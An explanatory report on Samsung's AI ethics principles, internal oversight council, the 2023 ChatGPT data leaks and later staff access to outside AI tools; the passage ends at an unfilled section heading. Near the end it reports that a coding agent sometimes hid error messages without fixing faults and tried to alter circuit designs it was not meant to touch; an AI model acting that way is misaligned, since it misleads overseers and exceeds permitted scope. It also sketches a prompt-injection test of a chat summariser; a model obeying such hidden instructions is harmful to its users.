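# Samsung Electronics' AI ethics principles and governance, 2019 to 2025

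## Samsung's AI ethics principles

Samsung Electronics is a South Korean company that makes phones, televisions, home appliances and semiconductors, and builds artificial intelligence (AI) into many of them. In January 2019 it announced three ethical principles for its AI work: fairness, transparency and accountability. It has since rewritten the principles, created internal bodies to apply them, restricted and then reopened staff access to outside AI tools such as ChatGPT, and signed international commitments on AI safety. Samsung wrote the principles itself and can change them at any time. It last changed them in June 2026.

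Samsung's *Sustainability Report 2019* (2019) lists a workforce of 309,630 people and sales of more than half a billion devices a year. The company now has two main divisions. The DX Division (Device eXperience) makes phones, televisions and home appliances, and the DS Division (Device Solutions) makes semiconductors. Before Samsung formed DX, consumer electronics and mobile devices were separate divisions. Based on figures in Samsung's *Sustainability Report 2021* (2021), those two brought in about two thirds of the three divisions' combined sales, and semiconductors brought in the rest.

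Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, code or images in response to a request. On-device AI runs on the phone or appliance itself rather than on a remote server, so it can process messages and photographs without sending them off the device. Samsung was already promoting chips for on-device processing when it announced the principles. Its best-known consumer AI at the time was Bixby, a voice assistant that was spreading from phones to televisions and refrigerators. Generative features came to its phones later.

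### How the principles came about

On 9 November 2018 Samsung joined the Partnership on AI, a consortium founded in 2016 in which companies, universities and civil society groups discuss good practice. Partnership on AI (2018) listed it among ten new members that month, alongside the BBC, the New York Times and the American Psychological Association. In its own announcement, Samsung (2018) committed to joining a working group on collaboration between people and AI systems, but not to meeting any standard. It also planned to take part in research on safety, transparency and the social and economic effects of AI.

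Another of the Partnership's working groups was called "Fair, Transparent and Accountable AI". Samsung chose the same three words two months later, perhaps only because they were common in the field.

On 7 January 2019, at the CES electronics show in Las Vegas, Samsung announced a "core AI philosophy" of fairness, accountability and transparency. The announcement was part of a long press release about televisions, refrigerators and robots (Samsung, 2019). One sentence explained that the philosophy meant making algorithms inclusive, giving priority to users' information and privacy, and being clear about what the company does with people's data. The sentence does not mention explaining an AI system's output or telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

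Samsung's 2019 sustainability report confirms that the company unveiled the principles during CES 2019. The Korean edition, *지속가능경영보고서 2019* (2019), describes this as the first time Samsung had made them public. The commitment is stronger in the English edition, where Samsung said it would make every effort to have the principles "dictating every decision" from development to rollout, than in the Korean, where it said it planned to work towards making them a basis for decisions. Staff guidelines and training were still to come.

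A fuller text followed within eighteen months in Samsung's *Sustainability Report 2020* (2020), released on 12 June of that year (Samsung, 2020), with three clauses under each principle. An undated page on the company's US website, *AI Ethics*, contains the same nine clauses word for word. Its introduction differs slightly from the one in the 2020 report. The slogan "Always Learning", used in both the 2019 and 2020 reports, has become "Always Getting Better", so the page probably dates from after June 2020. It probably also predates 2024, when staff training became compulsory, because Samsung still describes the training there as a plan.

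The same introduction appears in *Samsung Principles for AI Ethics*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, states in a disclaimer that it neither vets nor endorses the contents.

### What each principle promises

The longest statement of the principles is Samsung's eight-page *AI Ethics Principles*. It is undated, but it refers to training being mandatory "since 2024", so it must be from that year or later. This report calls it "the 2024 document". It applies to all employees in "developing and using AI", which includes staff who only use AI tools. The earlier text concerned the AI that Samsung builds.

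Samsung's fairness principle commits the company to upholding human rights, including dignity, autonomy and freedom of expression. Samsung says it will work to avoid discrimination on grounds such as gender, ethnicity, nationality, income, sexual orientation and political or religious belief. It also promises to minimise bias from the moment it collects data, and to support research into a tool for detecting bias. It wants everyone to be able to use its AI, whatever their physical abilities.

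Transparency covers disclosure, explanation and personal data, the last of which many companies would put under privacy. Samsung will tell users that a product contains AI, and its AI should not pass itself off as human. The company will try to describe an AI system's purpose, functions and limits in language that users understand. Samsung also says it collects the minimum personal data, handles it openly and safely, and respects users' choices.

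Accountability is the most loosely defined of the three principles. The word usually means that somebody answers for what goes wrong, but Samsung uses it to cover social responsibility, safety and security, and a corporate culture of contributing to society through AI. Staff have guidelines for checking their own work, and an internal council oversees it, but the document gives customers no way to complain and offers no remedy to people harmed by a system. The earlier text had neither.

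All of this concerns devices and their users. The principles apply to all employees, including those in DS, but no clause covers how customers use the memory chips and processors that Samsung sells for other companies' AI.

### What changed between 2020 and 2026

The table lists the nine 2020 clauses beside their successors. The last column reflects the explanatory text that the 2024 document adds under each heading.

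| Subject | Public by June 2020 | 2024 document | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | "will apply the values of equality and diversity" | "support human rights, fairness, and diversity" | Stronger: international standards and a list of grounds for discrimination |
| Bias | "will not encourage or propagate" unfair bias | "committed not to reinforcing nor propagating" it | Mixed: softer wording, but now covers data collection |
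| Access | "will endeavor to provide easy access" | "endeavor to provide AI that is easily accessible" | No real change |
| Disclosure | users "will be aware" that they are interacting with AI | "enable users to be aware" | Stronger: AI should not pose as a human |
| Explanation | AI "will be explainable" | "support AI that is explainable" | Weaker |
| Personal data | collection and use "will be transparent" | "support to protect" users' privacy | Stronger: minimum collection, respect for choices |
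| Responsibility | "will apply" social and ethical responsibility | "strive to fulfill the social responsibility" | Weaker |
| Security | AI "will be adequately protected" | "strive to ensure" that it is safe and secure | Mixed: softer verb, wider scope |
| Benefit to society | "will work to benefit society" | "strive to make contributing to society" | Little change |

Every clause of Samsung's 2020 principles contains the word "will", but none of the nine headline clauses in the 2024 version does. The newer clauses instead use the verbs "support", "endeavour", "enable" and "strive", and Samsung can keep a commitment to strive for something without achieving it. However, the English of the 2024 document is clumsy ("Fariness" appears as a heading), so some of the softer verbs may be a translator's choice rather than a lawyer's. The explanatory text also still uses "will", stating that Samsung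 will uphold human rights and will inform users that they are dealing with AI.

The change to the explanation clause is harder to attribute to translation, because its object changed as well as its verb. The 2020 principles said AI should be explainable so that users could understand "its decision or recommendation", as far as technology allowed. A customer could read that as a right to ask why a system had produced a particular result. In the 2024 document, Samsung offers an explanation of the system's purpose and limits, which a help page can provide. For generative AI this may be more honest, since nobody can yet reliably explain why a large language model wrote one sentence and not another. But the 2020 clause already had an exception for what was technically infeasible, so Samsung could have kept the aim and relied on the exception.

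The clearest gain in the 2024 document is on human rights, a phrase that does not appear in the nine clauses of 2020. The document refers to the International Bill of Human Rights, which consists of the Universal Declaration and the two UN covenants of 1966, and to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what companies should do to avoid harming people and to repair any harm. Samsung had already cited the Guiding Principles in its 2019 report, in connection with factory labour, and had written in general terms that AI design should take human rights into account. The 2024 document adds an explicit link between these standards and AI, which gives critics an external standard to judge Samsung by that words like "fairness" do not provide.

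The current web version, which Samsung last updated on 26 June 2026, mostly tidies the language and does not noticeably strengthen or weaken any promise in the principles themselves. In the 2024 document, Samsung promised to "ensure appropriate risk" in proportion to the dangers of AI; the current version corrects this to appropriate risk prevention. It also replaces a "verification tool" for bias with "diagnostic tools".

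The companion page, Samsung's *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, slightly weakens a commitment on model cards, which are standard documents that record how an AI model was built, tested and meant to be used. Samsung's 2024 list of measures included monitoring the writing of these cards, whereas the 2026 list has the company providing guidelines for preparing them. Neither the 2024 document nor the 2026 page mentions the Partnership on AI among Samsung's outside collaborations, so it is unclear whether the company is still active there.

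### Applying the principles to a product

Samsung has given at least one example of how it applies the principles. *Samsung Electronics Home Appliance Division Obtains Korea's First 'AI Management System Certification'*, in Asia Business Daily, describes their use in the Bespoke Jetbot AI, a robot vacuum cleaner that recognises objects on the floor. For fairness, Samsung widened the training data, for instance on dog breeds, as the product reached new regions. For transparency, only the user could see the record of recognised objects, and the company kept it for no more than 24 hours. For accountability, Samsung used encryption and limited access.

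Two of the three measures are about data protection, which suggests that Samsung's engineers interpret "transparency" and "accountability" more narrowly than the policy describes them. The 24-hour limit is also far more precise than the principles, which set no numerical requirements for products.

A phone feature that summarizes long group chats is a harder case. Fairness would require it to handle a regional dialect about as well as the standard language, and to describe the same quarrel the same way whatever ethnicity the senders' names suggest. An outsider could test this by comparing its summaries of several hundred matched conversations that differ only in names or dialect. The test might well reveal a gap, but it would not establish a breach, because Samsung has never stated how large a gap it would count as unfair.

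According to the 2024 document, Samsung staff use a checklist to look for bias in the data that AI uses and generates, and the company discards any data with biased content. Taken literally, this is one of the most demanding commitments in the document, and it is hard to keep for a language model trained on large amounts of ordinary writing. Samsung does not say how much data it has checked or discarded.

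Transparency is easier to check. Any owner can see whether the phone labels the summary as AI-generated, and a missing label would clearly breach the principle. Anyone can also check whether any explanation Samsung provides warns that a summary may omit or misstate something important. Owners can test whether the feature runs on the device by switching off the phone's connections and trying it. If the summary depends on a server, a researcher can detect the traffic, but not how long the server keeps the messages or what else the company does with them. A user had an arguable claim under the 2020 wording to be told why the summary skipped a particular message, but has almost none under the current wording.

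The natural way to test accountability is to attack the model. Independent researchers can do what a stranger might, and send a message containing hidden instructions that the model might obey while summarising the chat. One successful attack would expose a real weakness, but it would not prove that Samsung broke its promise to run a security process and take precautions in proportion to the risk. To determine whether Samsung kept that promise, an investigator would need the completed checklists, the model card and the results of any testing before release. Samsung's policy provides for all of these but does not commit the company to publishing them, so the texts are good evidence of what the company promised but very little evidence of what its engineers did.

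## Who oversees the principles inside Samsung

Samsung relies on an internal council to turn its three principles into engineering practice. It set up the council in April 2021, a little over two years after announcing the principles, and has since changed the council's name, membership and, apparently, reporting line. Almost everything known about the council comes from Samsung.

### From the AI Ethics Council to the AI Governance Council

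Samsung (2022) described the original body, the AI Ethics Council, in that year's sustainability report. Its members came from Samsung Research, the company's central research arm, and the Compliance Team, which checks that staff follow the law and internal rules. Vice president Lee Ju-hyeong headed the council. Its job was to support and train developers, and Samsung did not mention any power to stop a product.

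The same report gives an example of the questions that reach developers. Kim Tae-hyung, a software quality manager, pointed out that blocking the recognition of children's speech might be safer for some products but might also be discriminatory. Samsung promises both safety and equal access in its principles and does not rank them. It did not say how it resolved the question or whether the council was involved.

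By the 2024 document, Samsung had added supervision to the council's duties. Important issues now went to the Sustainability Committee, a board committee that Samsung had formed in July 2021. On the page Samsung updated in June 2026, the council is called the AI Governance Council, and the AI Strategy Team has joined it. Important issues go to an AI Strategy Committee chaired by the CEO, and the page does not mention the board.

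Samsung (2026) gives a different account in its latest sustainability report, as the table shows.

| Samsung's account | Name of the council | Departments named | Where important issues go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 report | AI Ethics Council | Samsung Research, Compliance Team | Not stated |
| 2024 document | AI Ethics Council | Samsung Research, Compliance Team | The board's Sustainability Committee |
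| 2026 report | AI Governance Council, with the old name in places | AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research, Compliance Team | The board's Sustainability Committee |
| Web page, June 2026 | AI Governance Council | AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research, Compliance Team | The AI Strategy Committee, chaired by the CEO |

The new name probably dates from between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The 2025 sustainability report listed Samsung's main councils on social matters, which dealt with labour and human rights, privacy, security and product quality, but it listed no AI body and had no chapter on AI ethics (Samsung, 2025). The 2026 report has both. This is weak evidence for the date, because the 2025 list also left out the AI Ethics Council, which already existed. The change is better evidence that Samsung now ranks the council among its main governance bodies.

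It is less clear whether the board still hears about AI problems. The 2026 report says key issues go to the board's Sustainability Committee, but that sentence uses the council's old name, so Samsung may have copied it from an earlier text. However, the same chapter opens by naming the Sustainability Committee and the CEO's committee (there called the AI Strategy Council) as joint leaders of the work, and Samsung must have written that after creating the CEO's committee. Most likely, the board committee keeps a formal role while the CEO's committee handles most issues. Two chief executives signed the report, and Samsung does not say which of them chairs the CEO's committee.

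Reporting to management has some advantages. A chief executive can delay a launch or give a safety team more people. A committee of executives also probably knows the products better than a board committee that must also cover environmental policy and shareholder returns. But Samsung would lose independent oversight. The Sustainability Committee includes every independent director (a board member from outside management), and none of them has a product to ship. If problems go no higher than the CEO, the people who decide whether a risk is serious also bear the cost of fixing it. The AI Strategy Team has a similar conflict, because it plans the company's AI strategy, runs the CEO's committee and sits on the council that checks developers' work.

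An independent body, the Samsung Compliance Committee, also monitors Samsung Electronics and six other companies in the Samsung group. It launched in February 2020 and meets monthly on matters such as sponsorship and transactions within the group. On 10 November 2026 it held a workshop on compliance and AI for about 80 people, where compliance staff from Samsung Electronics gave one of the talks (황, 2026, *삼성준법감시위원회, AI 시대 준법경영 대응 방안 논의*). So the committee is taking an interest in AI, but Samsung's AI policy texts give it no role in enforcing the principles.

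### The tools staff use

The council's first project was a pair of templates, the model card and the data card. A data card records a dataset's origin and contents, and a model card does much the same for a model. Before 2021 developers kept such records in whatever form they liked. In the 2022 report, Lyu Dug-in, who planned the cards, said they were standardised because a feature that one team builds may end up in another team's product, and the second team needs to know how it works. For example, a speech recogniser built for phones might perform badly in a noisy kitchen, and the refrigerator team could learn this from a good card.

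It is unclear whether anyone checks that teams fill in the cards. The June 2026 page no longer includes the 2024 promise to monitor this, but Samsung still lists monitoring in its 2026 report, so the company may have changed only its description of the practice.

The self-assessment checklist for bias in data includes a feedback process meant to keep discarded material from being used again. An internal implementation guide covers the other stages, from design to operation. Self-assessment is a weak check because teams working to a deadline review their own work, and Samsung does not say whether the council rechecks a sample.

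Monitoring and alert systems are meant to catch bias in running services before it causes serious harm. Samsung explains how this works only for Bixby. Staff write a policy on sensitive language for each country that reflects its laws and social norms, and build a database of terms on subjects such as religion, race and crime. They develop software that recognises those terms, test it with searches, and update the database as new issues arise. The description barely changed between the 2022 and 2026 reports. A word list is easy to test and correct, but it will miss biased answers that contain no sensitive words, which generative AI can easily produce.

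Samsung's AI red team attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses. Samsung set it up to test generative AI for malfunctions, misuse, leaks of personal information, harmful or dangerous content, and bias. In the 2024 document, this measure consisted only of the red team. By June 2026, Samsung described the team as one part of a wider set of "AI safety diagnostic processes". In its policy texts, Samsung does not give the team's size or say whether the team can hold back a release.

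Training began in November 2021 with an online course on regulation, the principles and the new cards. Samsung later added special courses for its AI experts and has required all employees to take AI ethics training since 2024.

### The missing numbers

Samsung requires AI ethics training for all employees, of whom it had 262,647 at the end of 2024, but has not said how many completed it. Samsung (2024) counted 138,742 people in compliance training in 2023, and the 2025 report counted 138,414 in 2024, but those figures cover only sites in Korea and are not for AI ethics. The 2025 report also counts 254,003 people in anti-corruption training worldwide. AI ethics training is not listed separately, even for the first year it was mandatory.

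Samsung also does not say how many AI systems the council has reviewed, or how many it has changed, delayed or stopped. It does publish a count for privacy, stating in the 2026 report that its system for reviewing privacy questions in products and services handled 8,897 cases in 2025. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) cites the German software company SAP, which requires an ethics assessment for every AI project and has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years, declining projects that fall short. Without a similar count from Samsung, outsiders cannot tell whether the council examines every major product or mainly writes templates, though a count alone would not prove that its reviews were any good.

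### The ISO certificate

Samsung cites only one outside examination of its AI management, the certification of its home appliance business. On 15 June 2023, that business announced that it was the first in Korea to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The standard covers areas such as policies, responsibilities and risk assessment, but does not set minimum levels of accuracy or fairness for particular products.

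The Korea Standards Association carried out the assessment, which, according to Asia Business Daily, examined whether the business properly managed security, fairness, transparency and the quality of its data and systems, from planning and development through mass production to disposal. A Samsung official said the certificate mattered because it covered the whole management system and not just individual products. Fourteen types of appliance and service already had an "AI+" certification, and the robot vacuum cleaner and a home care service had another for reliability.

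The certificate does not cover phones, televisions or semiconductors. That leaves out the phones on which Samsung later introduced its best-known generative features.

The certificate was also awarded six months before the final version of ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023, so the Korea Standards Association must have used a draft. Neither Samsung nor Asia Business Daily says which one. A late draft usually resembles the finished standard, so the assessment probably still has some value. Samsung still cites the 2023 certificate on its current page, without mentioning the draft or any later assessment. Certificates for management systems normally last three years, so this one would have lasted until June 2026.

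### How outsiders rate Samsung

Two organisations have rated Samsung on subjects that include AI governance, with very different results. Samsung (2023) announced in March 2023 that the World Benchmarking Alliance, which compares companies' contributions to the UN's development goals, had ranked it seventh out of 200 companies in the Digital Inclusion Benchmark. Ranking Digital Rights, which assesses what technology companies disclose about privacy and freedom of expression, has placed Samsung near the bottom in both its assessments of the company since the council began.

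| | 2022 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 26% | 28% |
| Rank | 11th | 12th |
| Governance | 29% | 27% |
| Freedom of expression | 17% | 12% |
| Privacy | 29% | 37% |
| Policies in force on | 1 November 2021 | 1 August 2024 |

The 2022 edition of Ranking Digital Rights' *Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* found no evidence that Samsung assessed the effects of its algorithmic systems on human rights. Its research cut-off came seven months after Samsung launched the council and in the same month as the first training course, so the researchers had little to find.

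The 2025 edition of Ranking Digital Rights' *Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* reports that Samsung was the only one of the 14 companies to ground its AI principles unambiguously in international human rights standards. Samsung must therefore have adopted that wording by 1 August 2024. But the report found no published operational policies on how Samsung develops and uses algorithms, and no evidence that the company examined the human rights effects of its AI, and it called for both.

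Samsung's internal implementation guide may be the kind of operational policy the 2025 raters wanted, but they could not give the company credit for it because Samsung has not published it. In its 2026 report, Samsung mentions tools to support "fundamental rights impact assessments", but the AI ethics chapter does not describe a completed assessment. The 2025 rating is too early to reflect that report or the AI Governance Council.

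The two rankings differ mostly because they measure different things. The Digital Inclusion Benchmark covers access to technology, digital skills, trustworthy use and innovation. Samsung earned credit for a sign language guide on its televisions and for training young people in software, which have nothing to do with AI governance. Ranking Digital Rights looked at one service, Samsung's version of Android, and marked the company down heavily for saying nothing about government demands for user data, which also has little to do with AI governance. Neither overall score is a reliable measure of Samsung's AI ethics.

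The Digital Inclusion Benchmark's AI criteria were undemanding in 2023. Companies received credit for having principles and a body to oversee them, and Samsung had both. Having both was still unusual. The World Benchmarking Alliance found published AI principles at 44 of the 200 companies in that edition, and AI governance bodies such as ethics committees at only 19 companies in 2023. By September 2024 the figures were 71 and 41. A coalition of investors and civil society groups convened by the Alliance has since started asking companies how they apply their principles, who oversees the work, and whether they assess its effects on human rights. Ranking Digital Rights asks much the same questions, so Samsung's seventh place does not show that it would do well on them.

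Samsung publicised its seventh place in its newsroom. Neither of Ranking Digital Rights' profiles includes a reply from the company. The coalition's 64 investors together managed $11.3 trillion by November 2025. The World Benchmarking Alliance reported that, of the five largest technology companies by revenue, which include Samsung, only Microsoft was actively engaging with the coalition.

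## The ChatGPT leaks of 2023 and the limits on staff use

In March 2023, within three weeks of getting access to ChatGPT, employees in Samsung's DS Division (semiconductors) entered confidential program code and a meeting transcript into it. Samsung first limited the size of prompts in DS. From 1 May it banned generative AI tools in the DX Division (phones, televisions and appliances), although the reported leaks had all happened in DS. It called the ban temporary, but most DX staff could not use outside AI tools until June 2026.

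| Date | DX Division | DS Division |
|---|---|---|
| Before 11 March 2023 | ChatGPT blocked | ChatGPT blocked |
| 11 March 2023 | Still blocked | ChatGPT allowed |
| By 30 March 2023 | Still blocked | 1,024-byte limit on each prompt |
| 1 May 2023 | Ban on all generative AI tools | Heavy restrictions, perhaps a full ban |
| Spring 2025 | Reported access for some departments | Reported access for some departments |
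| 12 June 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude allowed | Some use of Claude; reports differ on ChatGPT |
| 21 June 2026 | OpenAI agreement covers all staff | OpenAI agreement covers staff in Korea |

### The three leaks

Jeong (2023) first reported the leaks in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, an exclusive in the magazine Economist Korea on 30 March. Samsung had blocked ChatGPT at its workplaces for fear of leaks, but DS lifted the block on 11 March to help staff keep up with the technology. A notice from DS asked staff to be careful with internal information and not to enter anything private.

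One employee got an error while running a program that downloads measurements of chipmaking equipment from a database, copied all the faulty source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another entered code for identifying defective equipment and analysing yield, the share of chips that work, and asked ChatGPT to optimise the code. A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, transcribed it with Clova, an app from the Korean internet company Naver, and pasted the transcript into ChatGPT to get minutes. The meeting's contents had therefore probably passed through one outside service before they reached OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

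All three were using ChatGPT for routine work that it does well, which may be why a general notice did not stop them. Samsung began investigating them, with discipline to follow if necessary, and capped each prompt at 1,024 bytes, roughly 1,000 characters of code or about 340 characters of Korean in the most common encoding. The cap would stop staff from pasting in a long program or transcript at once, but they could still send it in pieces or enter a confidential yield figure. Samsung also warned DS staff that it might block ChatGPT again if there was another accident.

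### Where the text went

Prompts typed into ChatGPT are stored on outside servers, and Samsung told its staff that it could not get such data back. OpenAI could also use the prompts to train later models, because users of the consumer service consented to this by default (Mah, 2023, *OpenAI Announces New Ways To Manage Your Data in ChatGPT*). Users could opt out, but only through a form that some found cumbersome, according to the law firm Proskauer (2023). By contrast, CIO Dive reported that when companies connected their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI did not train on their data without their agreement and kept the data for 30 days by default.

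On 25 April 2023, almost four weeks after Jeong's article, OpenAI gave ordinary users the option to turn off their chat history (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data*, 2023). With history off, OpenAI would not train on new conversations but would still keep them for 30 days (OpenAI, *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*). This option would have reduced the risk to Samsung, but the code would still have left the company.

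These cases count as leaks because confidential material had reached a server where another company's staff might read it. Farooqui (2025), writing for the Samsung news site SamMobile, went further and stated that some of the source code became part of ChatGPT's data sets. Aju Daily quoted a message in which Samsung told DX staff that other people might receive the company's confidential information in answers to their own questions.

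There is no public evidence that ChatGPT revealed Samsung's code to outsiders. David C and Paul J had described the risk in *ChatGPT and large language models*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on 14 March 2023, three days after DS opened access. They explained that a model does not automatically absorb what people type into it. For a stranger to see Samsung's code, OpenAI would have had to include it in later training, and the resulting model would have had to reproduce it. David C and Paul J thought providers would almost certainly use stored queries in some way to develop their services, but whether OpenAI used these ones is unknown. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because few people outside Samsung would recognise the code and Samsung would have little reason to announce that it had turned up.

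The text could also have become public without being used to train the model. David C and Paul J warned that outsiders might hack stored queries or that a provider might accidentally make them public. In the same month as the Samsung leaks, a ChatGPT bug let a small percentage of users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of 1.2% of active subscribers to the paid version, according to CIO Dive. No report connects the bug to Samsung's material.

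### The memo to DX staff

On 28 April 2023 Samsung sent DX staff a memo banning ChatGPT and similar generative AI tools, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Carrier Management. The ban covered company-owned computers, tablets and phones, as well as Samsung's internal networks, but not the devices Samsung sells to consumers. Staff could still use the tools on their own devices, but Samsung asked them not to enter company information or personal data that could reveal its intellectual property. Anyone who broke the rules risked discipline "up to and including termination of employment".

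Samsung also cited an April survey of DX staff, in which 65% of respondents saw a security risk in such tools. This is weak support for a ban because the press reports do not give the number of respondents, and the survey followed soon after news of the leaks. Employees could also see a risk and still want access.

The restriction was to last until Samsung had prepared security measures that would let staff use generative AI safely. In the meantime, it promised in-house tools for translation, summarising documents and software development, and was working on ways to block uploads of sensitive information. Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, says Samsung clarified later that the ban was temporary, but Samsung had already called it temporary in the passages of the April memo that other journalists quoted.

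Reports differ on when Samsung told staff about the ban. An early version of the Bloomberg story in The Japan Times says Samsung notified staff on Monday, 1 May. *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023) dates the memo to Friday, 28 April. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) resolves the conflict by reporting that Samsung confirmed it had issued the memo the week before and that the ban took effect on 1 May.

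They also disagree about the leaks. Kim mentions one engineer who uploaded source code to check it for errors, which matches the first of Jeong's three cases. Jo counts three cases but, like Bloomberg, places them in April, which cannot be right because Jeong had already described them on 30 March. There could have been another leak in April, but no report describes one.

Jeong had reported in March that DX still prohibited ChatGPT, so it is harder to explain why the division needed a ban. DX may have relaxed its rule in April, but Samsung was more likely widening an existing rule, because Jeong mentions only ChatGPT, whereas the memo covered generative AI in general, set a rule for personal devices and made dismissal a possible penalty.

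DS, the division that had the leaks, may have ended up with the milder rule. Company officials told Kim that DS had sharply curtailed the use of generative AI but had not banned it. But Jo wrote that Samsung had told DS staff to stop using the tools for work. Later descriptions of a "complete ban" in 2023, such as Song's (2026) in *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini*, go further than the reports from the time support.

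The evidence for the memo is much better than the evidence for the leaks. Bloomberg and the news agency AFP both saw the text, and Samsung confirmed the ban to both. Their quotations differ slightly, perhaps because of translation. Samsung is "banning" the tools in AFP's version, carried by Channels TV (2023), and "temporarily restricting" them in Bloomberg's. The details of the three leaks come mainly from Jeong, and a Samsung official declined to confirm them. CIO Dive and The Register relied on the Korean report. Bloomberg's account of the memo supports the claim that engineers uploaded source code, but AFP found only unspecified "instances of misuse" in it.

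A genuine memo is good evidence of what Samsung told its staff, but it cannot show whether Samsung dismissed anyone, how well it blocked the tools, or how many employees kept using them at home.

### From Samsung Gauss to ChatGPT Enterprise

Samsung unveiled its in-house substitute, Samsung Gauss, on 8 November 2023 (The Korea Daily, *Samsung unveils generative AI model ‘Gauss’*). Samsung (2023) described three models, for language, code and images. The language model could draft emails, summarise documents and translate, and a coding assistant called code.i could explain code and generate test cases. Samsung had promised these tools in the memo, and they covered much of the work the three DS employees had used ChatGPT for.

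The first reported loosening of the limits came in spring 2025. On 1 May, exactly two years after the DX ban took effect, Farooqui reported that Samsung Electronics and two affiliates, Samsung Display and the battery maker Samsung SDI, had widened access to ChatGPT under separate security procedures. The main users were departments working with AI technologies, not those developing products. TechBriefly (2026) dates Samsung's change of policy to late 2025. Both dates may be right if the company began with limited access and planned to widen it later.

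In April and May 2026 Samsung tested Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude with 2,500 employees and surveyed their preferences. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"* lists product planning, marketing, work in several languages and analysis of market and customer data among the intended uses. On 9 June Samsung announced that all its affiliates could use the three services. *Samsung launches sweeping AI transformation under Lee Jae-yong* (Kim, 2026) attributes the move to a fear of falling behind.

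DX opened all three services to its staff on 12 June 2026. Staff had to complete security training to get access, according to Digital Today. Samsung seems to have opened the services before it had finished writing the rules for them. On the eve of the launch, Herald Business reported that the company still planned to develop detailed policies for different roles and was building a security framework to manage the risks.

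Gauss remains in use alongside the outside services. A company official said in The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* that Gauss connects to Samsung's internal systems.

On 21 June OpenAI announced an agreement to supply Samsung with ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations, and Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) describes the deployment as one of the company's largest. The agreement covers all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and all DX employees worldwide, so it includes DS staff in Korea but not those elsewhere.

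It is unclear when DS staff got ChatGPT. TechBriefly reported that DS already used Claude and opened ChatGPT to staff on 12 June. But The Korea Times had reported the day before that DS had no final schedule for outside services, and Song wrote on 16 June that the division was still working to adopt ChatGPT and Gemini. The earlier use of Claude is more plausible, because SamMobile (2026), citing the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, reported that Samsung gave software developers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in May and later extended it to chip development.

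Under the new arrangement, Samsung relies on a contract and access controls instead of keeping staff away from the tools. OpenAI lists data protection, user management and security controls among the features of ChatGPT Enterprise. In April 2023, it said its planned business version would not train on customers' data by default. The 2026 announcement gives no terms for storage or training. The original danger remains, since an employee who pastes source code into an outside service is still sending it to another company.

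### Was the restriction justified?

Samsung had a good case for stopping the use of ChatGPT in spring 2023. It could not recall a trade secret once an employee had sent it to the chatbot, and a notice had just failed to prevent three leaks in under three weeks. OpenAI would not release its business subscription for months. Other companies with valuable secrets made similar decisions, including the chipmaker SK hynix, the steelmaker Posco and several large American banks, according to Jo. Korean chipmakers had particular reason for caution because, Song notes, former employees had taken technology to Chinese competitors.

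The length of the restriction is harder to defend. David C and Paul J advised organisations to keep sensitive information out of public chatbots, but also to let staff experiment without putting data at risk. They described two safer options, a private service from a cloud provider and a model on the organisation's own machines, and expected the second to be very expensive. Samsung started with the second, using Gauss, and offered most DX staff a private cloud service only in 2026. It could probably have given them an approved outside tool for non-confidential work much sooner.

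It is uncertain how much productivity Samsung lost because of the restrictions. SamMobile describes a chip verification task that took about two days with Claude Code instead of the usual month or more, and a driver project that took one day instead of about a month. If such savings are typical, another year of restrictions would mean a large loss of productivity. But these are two selected successes with a 2026 tool, and ChatGPT in 2023 was far less capable. Engineers also still have to review Claude Code's work, because it sometimes hid error messages without fixing the fault and tried to change core circuit designs it was not supposed to touch.

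Surveys of other companies have mixed results too. AI News' *Samsung opens ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex access after AI restrictions* (2026) cites a Deloitte report in which 66% of organisations saw gains in productivity or efficiency. It also cites a survey of 534 heads of mid-sized French companies by the public investment bank Bpifrance. Only 17% of those whose firms used generative AI reported saving time.

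A ban can also push staff towards their own phones. Samsung could cap or block prompts on its own network, but for private devices it could only set a rule and threaten punishment. An employee who wanted to save time on meeting minutes might have used a personal account, where Samsung would be much less likely to notice a leak. There are no public figures on how often this happened, so it is impossible to tell whether the ban reduced the total amount of confidential text staff sent to outside services.

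Samsung treated the leaks as an information security problem. The published passages of the memo do not mention its AI Ethics Principles, and none of the press reports mentions the AI Ethics Council having a role in the decision. Samsung came closest to connecting the two subjects when it announced Gauss and said its red team dealt with security and privacy problems with AI ethics in mind. That statement was about the AI Samsung was building, not its employees' use of ChatGPT.

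The 2024 document also applies the principles to employees' use of outside tools. Security training deals with only some of the problems these tools can cause. For instance, if a marketing employee uses ChatGPT to analyse customer data, the analysis could be unfair to some groups of customers, or use personal data in ways customers did not agree to, even if it reveals no trade secrets.

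## The Seoul commitments and Samsung's AI Safety Framework

In May 2024 Samsung joined 15 other companies in promising to publish a framework for managing severe risks from their most advanced AI. In February 2025 it published a five-page AI Safety Framework, which covers matters such as bias, privacy and attacks on consumer devices but sets no limit on severe risk. Whether Samsung broke its promise depends largely on whether any of its AI is advanced enough for the promise to apply. Its AI is probably not that advanced, but Samsung does not say so in the framework or on its AI ethics page.

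### What Samsung signed on 21 May 2024

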